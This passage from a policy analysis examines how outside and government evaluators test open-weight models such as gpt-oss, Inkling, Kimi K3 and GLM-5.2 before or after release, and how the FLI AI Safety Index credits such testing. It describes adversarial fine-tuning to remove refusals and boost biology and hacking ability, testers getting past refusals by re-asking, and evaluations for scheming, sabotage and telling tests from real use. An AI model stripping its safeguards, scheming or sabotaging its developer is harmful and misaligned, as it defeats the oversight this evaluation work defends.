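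The main safety work was the study by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI of how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect its own data, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests. Then they trained one version to use a web browser and answer expert biology questions, and another to solve hacking exercises drawn from a set of 264.

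In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one test and lower on the others. It was weaker than o3 at hacking, and neither model could complete a simulated network attack unaided. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability, and it concluded that gpt-oss did too. At that level, a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

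SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests on the retrained model. On average, the model scored about as well as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528, the open-weight model SecureBio used as its baseline. The outside evidence therefore suggested a small increase in what people could do with downloadable models.

Two more open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out after SecureBio had finished. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reports that it ran its own comparison and found them competitive with gpt-oss. It concluded that gpt-oss was unlikely to advance the biological abilities of open-weight models significantly. This may well be right, because OpenAI had given extra training to gpt-oss but not to its rivals, so the comparison probably understated what attackers could already do with the rivals. Still, OpenAI's case on marginal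 risk relied heavily on its own comparison, and that case became stronger because competitors released models during the testing, not because gpt-oss had become safer.

OpenAI asked outsiders to review its adversarial fine-tuning methods rather than repeat the experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few groups outside the major AI companies have the equipment and skills for such large experiments. The reviewers were SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI showed them a draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and held a one-hour question session with the researchers. The first results the reviewers saw were for o4-mini, not gpt-oss.

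METR (2025) describes a narrow task. Advice was in scope only if it would improve the tests for catastrophic risks and OpenAI could follow it within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Even important advice was out of scope if it would have taken two months. OpenAI also did not ask METR whether to publish the weights.

The review was useful within those limits. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent. Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. o3 had already passed the expert level on the other three biology tests, so a model's danger rating could depend on this one. METR asked for more checks. An earlier version of the test had overstated performance, so OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. It also trained gpt-oss on procedures with deliberate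 errors and added a similar test based on procedures not available online.

OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations from reviewers. One was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little gain from the rest. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from its danger criteria, which OpenAI rejected because no other test gave the same information.

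METR never got a clear account of what would make a model count as "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but would not show them to METR or explain how it had chosen them. So OpenAI may have had thresholds that would have stopped the release, but no outsider could check what they were or how close gpt-oss came to them.

### Inkling: four testers and one sentence of results

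Thinking Machines gave its four outside testers (Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research) the Inkling model itself. Handshake AI's work on vulnerable users covered suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could distinguish tests from real use.

Thinking Machines summarised all the results in one sentence. It said the testers had found no abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond existing open-weight models or, "where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models had. It did not say which of the four testers reached which finding.

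Findings about safeguards are of little use for judging the risk from a determined attacker, who will remove the safeguards. They matter more in Handshake AI's area. A distressed teenager using an app built on Inkling won't retrain the model, so the model's ordinary behaviour is the right thing to test.

Thinking Machines itself made and tested the helpful-only versions of Inkling, which corresponds to the first step of OpenAI's study. Thinking Machines does not describe taking a second step like OpenAI's, which was to train the model to be better at biology and hacking. The result therefore shows what Inkling could do without refusals, but not how much more dangerous a well-funded team could make it.

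Thinking Machines did not say whether FAR.AI, which tested for hacking and weapons-related abilities, also had a helpful-only version. If it did, an outsider checked the most important result. If FAR.AI had only the ordinary version, its failure to find dangerous abilities could partly reflect refusals that anyone can remove. The company also did not say how long the testers had, whether they could fine-tune the model, which checkpoint they used, or what they were free to publish. Its post includes no reports by the testers.

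A rater can learn more about outside involvement in gpt-oss than in Inkling, although Inkling's testers may have had better access. OpenAI and METR documented a limited review in detail. Thinking Machines named four organisations with relevant expertise, but didn't disclose enough for a rater to tell whether they had, for example, a week with a chat interface or two months with the weights.

### One model family in 37

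Both developers did more than most. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the American research organisation RAND, they argue that most existing methods were designed for closed models and miss risks particular to open weights. They propose four criteria for evaluating open-weight models. One family met all four, and most met none.

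The result fits Transformer's report that, within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. But the headline figure combines four criteria, so a rater can't use it to work out how many of the 37 families had outside testers. Some developers may also have run tests without making them public.

Some model families need more testing than others. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and would apply standard tests to models that only equal them. A rater who demanded 20 days of white-box testing for a small model with many stronger substitutes would waste the time of good testers, who are scarce.

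The RAND review, the paper on access levels and the survey of technical problems all call for deeper testing, but they share an author, Stephen Casper, who also counted the 7,000 modified models. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be. The case for removing safeguards before testing doesn't depend on them, because OpenAI's own result of zero on the biology questions is enough to support it.

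### When an outside test can change the decision

There is no evidence in either case that outsiders changed a decision to publish. The gpt-oss reviewers changed the experiment, and OpenAI says the experiment contributed to its decision. METR does not say in its account whether its advice contributed to the July postponement. Thinking Machines does not report making any changes to Inkling because of the testers.

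Inkling and gpt-oss may both have been safe enough to publish, so the tests weren't necessarily pointless. But a rater should ask whether a bad result could have stopped the release. For gpt-oss, OpenAI kept the threshold secret and did not ask METR about publication. Thinking Machines explained its standard for Inkling only after publishing the weights, and did not say how large an increase in risk would have counted as material.

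An outside test is most likely to affect the release decision if the testers know the standard in advance and report before the developer commits to a date. They also need a way to object without the developer's permission. OpenAI's contracts don't give them one. The excerpts it has published require testers to get written approval before publishing, and they treat results from unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information.

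OpenAI approved the text of METR's review, which appeared in October 2025, more than two months after the model. METR says it did not change its conclusions, and it openly criticised the secret thresholds. But OpenAI made METR remove a reference to differences between the draft study and the published one, so readers lost some evidence of what the outside advice had changed.

One of the contract excerpts exempts research based on versions that OpenAI has made public. For an open-weight model, this could let researchers repeat a test on the downloaded weights and publish the results without permission. Those results would help people judge the developer, but only after the weights were public.

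OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before the assessor publishes its findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a hosted model, because the company can repair the fault while it is still secret. With open weights, the time for repairs needs to end before the weights are published. Otherwise the public could download a faulty model while the assessors were still waiting to disclose the fault.

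*OpenAI新举措* (杨) reports that the company also plans to let outsiders assess models during training as well as just before release, and that METR and Redwood Research are among the organisations in talks. Earlier access could matter a lot for open weights. If testers find dangerous biological knowledge halfway through training, they can argue for leaving out some of the data, but a week before launch they can do little except ask for a delay.

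### Who chooses the testers, and what they assume

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both chose their own testers. OpenAI says it offers to pay all of its assessors, some decline, and payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but evaluators still depend on developers for access to the next model. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. METR's public criticism suggests that a tester chosen by the developer can still be frank, but one example doesn't show that such testers usually are.

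Developers can influence the result even if they don't choose friendly testers, because they usually decide which attackers to worry about. In the case of gpt-oss, METR points out that a biology start-up with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain the model for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which others could then misuse. OpenAI's assumptions excluded this case, and OpenAI did not ask METR to consider it. Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker, including their skills, money and time, before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their planned analysis before a trial. Outsiders could then challenge the description while there was still time to test a different one.

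### Results that go out of date

A test measures what a model can do with the methods the testers thought of. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have underestimated gpt-oss, including small training sets and simple tools. More attempts alone can also raise a score, and they estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. Few attackers could try that often on a live system without someone noticing, but an attacker searching for flaws in downloaded software could.

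People also keep finding better ways to use old models, and once a model's weights are public, people can only defend against any new dangers they discover. Tse and colleagues add that comparing a model with others on release day does not settle how much harm could follow, because users can train it further.

Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Outside testers can't remove this uncertainty, but they can report how hard they looked for danger, such as how much they spent and whether the model's performance was still improving when they stopped. A model that stayed far below a dangerous level after months of fine-tuning is a better candidate for publication than one that stayed just below it after a week of questions, even if both developers report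 that outsiders found no serious risk.

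## Which governments test open-weight models before release, and who can get a test?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines used private evaluators for gpt-oss and Inkling. A rater might want to give extra credit for a government test because, unlike a private evaluator, a government institute doesn't need developers as customers, and the American institute can test models in classified settings with staff from several agencies. But nearly all the published government tests of open-weight models came after release, and the companies best placed to get a test before release are large American developers that mainly sell closed models.

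### The United States

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements and had renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI policy, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none.

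CAISI's announcement does not restrict the agreements to closed models, and OpenAI and xAI have published weights before. These five companies may therefore be able to get an open-weight model tested before release. The announcement does not list the 40 evaluations, so a rater cannot tell from it whether this has happened.

CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese open-weight models, and the UK's AISI has tested some of the same ones.

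| Model | Weights published | First government report | Who tested it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | US | After |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | US | 36 days after |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | US, later UK | After |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | US, then UK | 22 days after |
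| Kimi K3 | Due by 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | US and UK together | Four days before |

(The date for GLM-5.2 is the one on the report's cover. The text quotes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI must have revised it later or misdated it.)

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on a test of exploiting known software flaws, against 42.2% for gpt-oss, although gpt-oss did better on a second hacking test. Moonshot could have used that comparison when deciding whether to publish the weights, but they had already been out for five weeks.

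CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that its staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on their own servers. They left its trained refusals in place, so they did not test the worst case, a model with those refusals removed. This probably made little difference for hacking, because GLM-5.2 never refused during ten tasks that involved building attacks. It could matter a lot for biology, where CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were right.

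Kimi K3 is the exception in the table, and its early test was somewhat reassuring about the weights yet to be released. UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target in 41 attempts, whereas the best closed models did so in about 20. But the early test depended on Moonshot hosting the model before releasing the weights, and the institutes did not report any special access.

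### A federal review for closed models only

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Officials previewed the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define those capabilities or that risk.

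According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), a developer can hand over such a model for up to 30 days before launch. Officials asked for versions as close to launch as possible. That would suit open weights quite well, since a nearly finished model is more likely to match the one people download. But testing this late leaves little time to fix anything.

The framework's definition of a covered model rules out a review before publication. The framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models once they are released, but this clause alone would not rule out a review, because testing a model before publication wouldn't restrict it afterwards.

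An American company that plans to host its model may be asked to wait a month for government testers, but one that plans to publish the weights of an equally capable model will not be. This is odd because only the first company could still correct a mistake after launch.

Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI policy at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as K3. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) attributes the poor fit to the framework's reliance on companies that want the US government's goodwill. This explains why a voluntary review would miss Moonshot, but not why it should leave out American developers of open weights. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested another motive, saying the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

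The exclusion may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws on American press reports, adds that exempt models might face review if their capabilities jumped. No extension seems to have followed. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

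Keeping the review framework secret also creates unfairness. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and Axios's sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. A rater that gave points for taking part would be rewarding companies for being invited, and it couldn't check whether they had followed rules it wasn't allowed to read.

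### The United Kingdom

AISI chooses which open-weight models to test, and it has concentrated on the strongest. It picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each may have been the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released. It also tested open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but kept those evaluations internal and published only the overall lag behind closed models.

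AISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro without using the developers' own services, which implies it tested them after their weights came out. Its study was public by 20 July 2026, when *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quoted it. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again. The study covers only hacking, so a developer could not cite it as evidence about biological risk. AISI does not appear to have published the fuller tests it planned for K3.

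AISI has examined closed models earlier than open-weight ones. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI developers, records that AISI received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for misaligned behaviour. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for hacking, biological and chemical abilities, and tried to break its safeguards. Both companies could offer a government tester a frontier model that no outsider could otherwise examine. A developer of a middling open-weight model has much less to offer, and AISI can download the model after its release.

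### The European Union

The EU relies mainly on developers to find outside testers. Companies can sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 require signatories to have independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow security and confidentiality rules.

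The developer must also give evaluators enough time, information, computing power and access, which can include access to the model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not store or analyse their test questions and answers without permission, because it could then train the model to do well on those questions.

A developer can skip outside evaluation only if the model is already proven to be about as safe as another, or if the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

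A fair comparison for a new open-weight model would be a model whose weights people can already download. A hosted model with a good safety record might be at least as capable, but its provider can still ban users, which an open-weight developer cannot do. A developer that writes to one busy evaluator a week before launch has not tried very hard to find a tester, so a rater would want to see the dates of its requests and the access it offered.

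The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of the largest open-weight models therefore have the same duty to evaluate and reduce risk as developers of closed ones. The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself to enforce the Act, but developers cannot book a test.

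OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral were on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the evaluator provisions. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. A company that does not sign still has to comply with the Act if it offers a model in the EU, but it has not promised to use independent evaluators as the code describes.

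### China

Chinese law requires a security assessment and a filing before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The 2023 measures behind this requirement govern services, so they do not clearly cover a company that only posts weights for download. The technical standard that followed in 2024 lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. These are mostly risks in what a chatbot tells its users, so a model could pass the assessment and still be very good at breaking into computers.

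Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) on evaluations of "general safety issues". CAICT is a research body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The answer accompanied the institute's entry for GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from 2025.

Z.ai said that outside evaluators could get a version without refusals, make unlimited requests, and publish after release without its approval. These terms gave more freedom than METR had with gpt-oss, but Z.ai did not make clear which of them applied to CAICT. Z.ai also reported outside tests of cyber-offence and scheming before the model was widely used inside the company, but did not name CAICT as the tester. The phrase "general safety issues" could mean anything from bomb-making to rude language.

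The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max or Meta's Llama 4. Because Meta is American, the lack of reported testing isn't limited to Chinese developers. A Chinese developer can apparently find an outside tester if it wants one.

### What a preference for British and American tests would reward

If a rater gives points for a test by CAISI or AISI before the weights come out, some developers will be able to earn them more easily than others. OpenAI and xAI have agreements with CAISI and would know whom to ask. Thinking Machines was not one of the five companies with agreements when it released Inkling, though it could presumably have approached CAISI, which is the US government's designated contact for AI companies. Moonshot would have to give an unreleased model to the government of China's main rival, and might not get permission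 at home. A university group would have to persuade one of the institutes that its model was worth the staff time.

The rater would partly be scoring nationality, size and diplomatic standing. American companies could also be affected. Conner notes that outsiders do not know whether the US framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company could lose points for not getting a British test that its own government forbids.

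The opposite mistake is to credit a company for a government report it had no part in. Moonshot's K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 drew government attention because they were strong Chinese models, and the institutes did not need either company's agreement to test them. A rater who counted reports without checking who provided access would reward both companies just for making models that governments wanted to examine.

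Some unequal scores may still be justified. If a grade is meant to measure how much is known about a model's dangers, an untested model should score lower even if its developer had no chance of a test. But a developer should not lose points for missing a test it could not get if the grade is meant to judge its conduct. Many readers will want both kinds of information, which a single score cannot provide.

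### Other ways to score it

A rater could accept a test from any competent independent body, including a private company, a university or another country's institute. Organizations outside government also have the necessary skill. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests that the private evaluator ran on its own copy of the model, ranging from short technical tasks to open-ended searches for flaws in real targets. UK AISI and CAISI had managed to run only some of their tests when K3 was available through Moonshot's service.

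The difficulty is deciding which testers count as competent and independent. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, so it has a commercial interest in keeping its customers. CAICT answers to a ministry that also promotes China's technology industry, which matters when judging its independence.

There are also reasons to doubt CAISI's neutrality. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in a NIST press release on its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directs CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. That is a legitimate research question, but American companies' scores were not at stake when the government chose it.

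CAISI's findings are less partisan than the press release. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability highly, but it also found the model probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. AISI's estimate of the model's hacking ability was similar. The two institutes work together, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but because the weights are open, other people can repeat many of the tests. A rater who doubts a CAICT or CAISI report can ask another group to run the same tests on the published model, provided that the first tester disclosed its methods and the checkpoint is the same.

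Raters could also give credit when an institute refuses a company's documented request for a test, much as the EU code excuses a developer that cannot find an evaluator. This would help small companies and Chinese ones. But a request takes little effort, and a company could send it late, offer poor access and still get credit when the institute declined. To guard against this, the rater could ask for a copy of the request, its date and the terms offered, and check that the company had also approached private evaluators. Even when the request was made in good faith, a refusal reveals nothing new about the model, so it probably shouldn't earn as much credit as a completed test.

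A rater could instead score only what the developer controls: whether it offered testers a helpful-only version of the model and enough time, whether they could publish without its permission, and whether it was prepared to hold the weights until they had finished. Both Moonshot and OpenAI can be scored this way, regardless of relations between their governments.

A weakness of this approach is that a company whose excellent offer nobody accepted could score as well as one whose model outside experts had spent a month trying to break. Developers also differ in what they can offer. OpenAI can pay for several evaluators and lend them computing power, whereas a small laboratory may be able to offer little more than an early copy of the weights. That is still valuable, because a tester with its own hardware can do more with the weights than with a generous API budget.

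## How do existing ratings treat these steps?

At least one well-known rating already gives credit for outside testing. The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year, and it asks developers who tested a model, how much access the testers had and whether they could publish. The index has no indicator for staged release, and the institute judges outside testing only on each company's flagship model. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss therefore earns almost no credit. The institute does not grade Moonshot or Thinking Machines.

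### How the index produces a grade

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public documents until 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

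The staff then arranged the facts in evidence sheets, which seven outside experts used to grade the companies. The experts gave one letter grade per domain, not a score for each indicator, and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain results.

Outside testing has no fixed value in points. It is one of six indicators under risk assessment, alongside the company's own tests for dangerous capabilities and its rewards for people who report faults. It is still important to the grade, because the grading guide describes a company with a D in risk assessment as having no external review and a company with a C as having a little external input.

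If better outside testing helped raise a company's risk assessment grade from an F (0) to a D (1), its overall score would rise by a sixth of a point. Z.ai would move from 0.88 to 1.05, or from a D- to a D. DeepSeek would move from 0.47 to 0.64 and still fail.

### The questions about outside testing

The survey offers five levels of access, from lowest to highest: the ordinary interface with filters on, the same interface with filters off, a helpful-only version, fine-tuning without safety checks, and direct access to the model's internals or weights. This scale suits open-weight models because it separates tests that keep removable safeguards in place from those that don't.

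Other questions cover the longest continuous period of access (from less than one week to more than five weeks), limits on the number of requests, and whether the company keeps records of the testers' work. Companies also say whether testers could publish freely, only after a review, or not at all.

The question about timing suits open weights less well. It covers whether outside tests finished before "broad internal deployment", when many of the company's own teams start using the model. That matters for a closed model that could do damage inside the company. When a company offers a model through an API before publishing its weights, a rater also needs to know whether the tests finished before each of those steps. The indicator refers only to testing "before public release". The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 after its public launch but before its weights were due, so it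 is unclear whether their tests would count, even if Moonshot had arranged them.

Two other survey questions are especially useful for open weights. One is whether the company released the same version that went through its final safety tests. The other is whether it trained the model to be better at dangerous tasks before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. OpenAI answered that it had not done this for GPT-5.5, because it considers a helpful-only version sufficient when it isn't releasing the weights. Its answer also mentioned its gpt-oss study, one of the few mentions of that work in the index.

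### What companies reported in December 2025

The previous edition's evidence sheet on outside testing had detailed entries for five companies and "Not Mentioned" for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Of the five with detailed entries, only Z.ai was known mainly for open weights.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest access | Could testers publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | CAICT | Helpful-only or base model | Not given | Yes, after release, without approval |
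| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Helpful-only or base model | Two to three weeks | Tests on the released model freely; earlier results only with approval |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Early versions of the model; level not given | Not given | After company review |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Google wrote the reports |
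| xAI, Grok-4 | Unnamed | Helpful-only or base model | More than five weeks | After company review |
| Meta, Llama 4; DeepSeek, R1; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Z.ai's terms for outside testers look generous compared with the others. Google and xAI limited testers' requests, but Z.ai did not, and all three said they kept no record of what testers asked or what the model answered. However, Z.ai's only named tester was CAICT, which had looked at general safety. The Future of Life Institute had much more outside testing to report for GPT-5. For instance, METR had examined whether the model could automate AI research or sabotage its developer's work, and SecureBio had tested it for biological risks.

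The closed developers' entries were generally fuller, but not always better. xAI reported the longest tester access but did not name any of the testers, so nobody could ask them about it. Google DeepMind did not name its testers either, and its own experts judged how severe the findings were and wrote them up.

"Not Mentioned" is also hard to interpret. The entries for Z.ai and xAI came from their survey answers, without which both companies might have appeared to have done nothing. Six months later, xAI skipped the summer survey, and its entry shrank from a full account to a note that its model documentation did not specify any outside testing. A rater has reason to lower a company's grade for not disclosing information, but the grade then reflects what the company disclosed as well as what it did.

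### The summer 2026 edition

The summer survey asked for more detail about independence, requiring companies to describe any financial, governance or commercial ties with each tester. OpenAI said it had no financial ties with CAISI, UK AISI or METR, though it gives all its testers free use of its models. It made no such statement about Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular. The new requirement made little difference for open-weight developers because most had no testers to describe.

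| Developer | Flagship and its weights | Outside testing before release | Risk assessment | Overall, December to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark, closed | Eight organisations involved | D+ | D to D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | GLM-5, open | None commissioned | F | D to D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max, closed | No public mention | F | D- to D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | V4, open | No public mention | F | D to F (0.47) |
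| Mistral | Large 3, open | No public mention | F | New entry, F (0.33) |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66, which is only a C+. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment.

Z.ai had earlier described CAICT's work, but in its summer answer it said it had commissioned no outside testing. The institute does not explain the change. Z.ai may have stopped using outside testers. Another possibility is that it used CAICT again and still truthfully answered no, because the summer question asks about independent organisations that tested for the dangerous capabilities a company considers most important. A general safety check by a government body might not qualify.

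Meta moved in the opposite direction, and reviewers noted that it had conducted more internal and external evaluations. It gave testers a helpful-only version of Muse Spark and said they had finished before most of its staff could use the model, whereas OpenAI's testers finished after that stage. But Meta had also stopped publishing its best model's weights. Muse Spark, which had plenty of outside testing, is a closed model, and no outside testing was reported for the open-weight Llama 4. Meta's better grade therefore does not show that the index has encouraged anyone to test open weights before publishing them.

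The reviewers had less to say about the other four. They considered Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited Alibaba with better benchmark results than they had expected. DeepSeek and Mistral received no "progress highlights", and reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently played down the most serious risks.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) advises Mistral and the three Chinese companies to each publish a full safety framework. It also advises the Chinese companies to do more safety research of their own and set up a whistleblower policy, and Mistral to improve its benchmark results. None of these recommendations involves testing a model before its weights are published, or holding the weights back. The web version of the index introduces its recommendations as ways to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". A developer that followed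 them closely could improve its grade without changing how it publishes weights.

### Releases that the index misses

The index counts outside testing only for a company's current flagship model, so it largely leaves out open-weight models from developers whose best models are closed. The affected models include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's smaller Qwen models.

The oddest result is for the indicator "Independent Review of Safety Evaluations", which measures whether outside experts checked the quality of a company's own dangerous-capability tests and its interpretation of the results. The Future of Life Institute marked all nine companies "Not Mentioned". OpenAI had asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang to do much of this for gpt-oss a year earlier, and METR had published its account. That review did not count because it covered a weaker model than OpenAI's flagship.

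The institute chose companies mainly by their models' ranking on a public leaderboard in April 2026, with at least one company from each of three continents. That left out Thinking Machines and Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 three months later. Z.ai previewed GLM-5.3 for security partners in August, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. A later edition could count the preview only if the reviewers decided it fit an existing indicator.

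None of the 37 indicator summaries mentions staged release, gated access or a delay before publishing weights. Two indicators can still reward such steps indirectly. The first is "Risk Treatment", which covers the precautions in a company's published safety framework. Meta's framework, for example, includes the option of giving defenders preferential access to a model with dangerous hacking abilities. Reviewers could count that in Meta's favour, but they would be judging a written plan, not a release.

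The second, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", is about whether people can remove a model's safety training. The evidence sheet lists xAI's frontier weights as "protected" and notes that xAI has released the weights of an older model, Grok-1. It lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral as having "fully released" their best models. xAI therefore gets some credit for publishing models only once they are old, whether or not it learned anything from the delay. A company partway through an API-first release on 3 June could also have counted as protecting its weights, even if it planned to publish them a week later.

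### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last in its first appearance in the index. It told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral argued that open weights let business customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model and build in the controls they need. It added that independently scrutinised open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* carries a similar comment, that the framework does not suit Mistral's way of developing models.

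Some of the indicators support this. Any developer that publishes its best weights will score badly on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, since nobody can reliably stop people from removing those safeguards. The survey also asks whether a company can roll back a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. Mistral could roll back its own service but not copies on other people's computers.

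Open weights should help a company under "User Privacy", where the institute asks whether people can run the company's best model on their own machines. The evidence sheet credits DeepSeek and Z.ai with this but seems to have no entry for Mistral. Mistral could fairly object, since another sheet in the same report lists its weights as public.

The fine-tuning and privacy indicators both belong to the current harms domain. Even if the institute had left that whole domain out of Mistral's average, the score could have risen from 0.33 to about 0.40 at most, which is still an F.

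Most of Mistral's other low marks have little to do with open weights. It had published no safety framework or whistleblowing policy, and it did not answer the survey. There was also no public mention of outside testing, though an open-weight developer can arrange it as easily as a closed one. Z.ai also publishes its best weights, yet it scored higher than xAI, which does not.

Mistral also did worse than other open-weight developers on the same automated tests. Its model came last of eight on all four of the institute's collections of safety benchmarks. (Muse Spark had no results.) On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses inappropriate requests, Mistral's model scored 0.40, compared with 0.78 for DeepSeek's and 0.94 for Z.ai's. These scores matter even if Mistral leaves refusals to its customers by design, because some people will use the model without adding any controls.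 Customers of DeepSeek and Z.ai are also free to adapt those companies' models, which start with stronger refusals.

Open-weight developers may even score too well on these benchmarks. Z.ai had the highest AIR-Bench score, 0.94, compared with 0.93 for GPT-5.5 and 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.7. But someone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing, so a high score is much weaker evidence of protection against deliberate misuse when the weights are open than when the model is hosted.

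Mistral's complaint could be widened to include the reviewers' priorities, which the arithmetic doesn't address. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that its reviewers share many of those concerns. A panel more worried about a few companies controlling AI might have given openness more credit. But it would still have had to decide whether scrutiny after publication can make up for a lack of scrutiny beforehand. It can only partly do so, because published weights can't be recalled if outsiders find a danger.

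### Other raters

The Future of Life Institute also describes several related ratings. None of its descriptions mentions staged release, but they are short, so one of these raters may have a criterion for it among its detailed questions. Each rater's scope still limits how much credit it could give.

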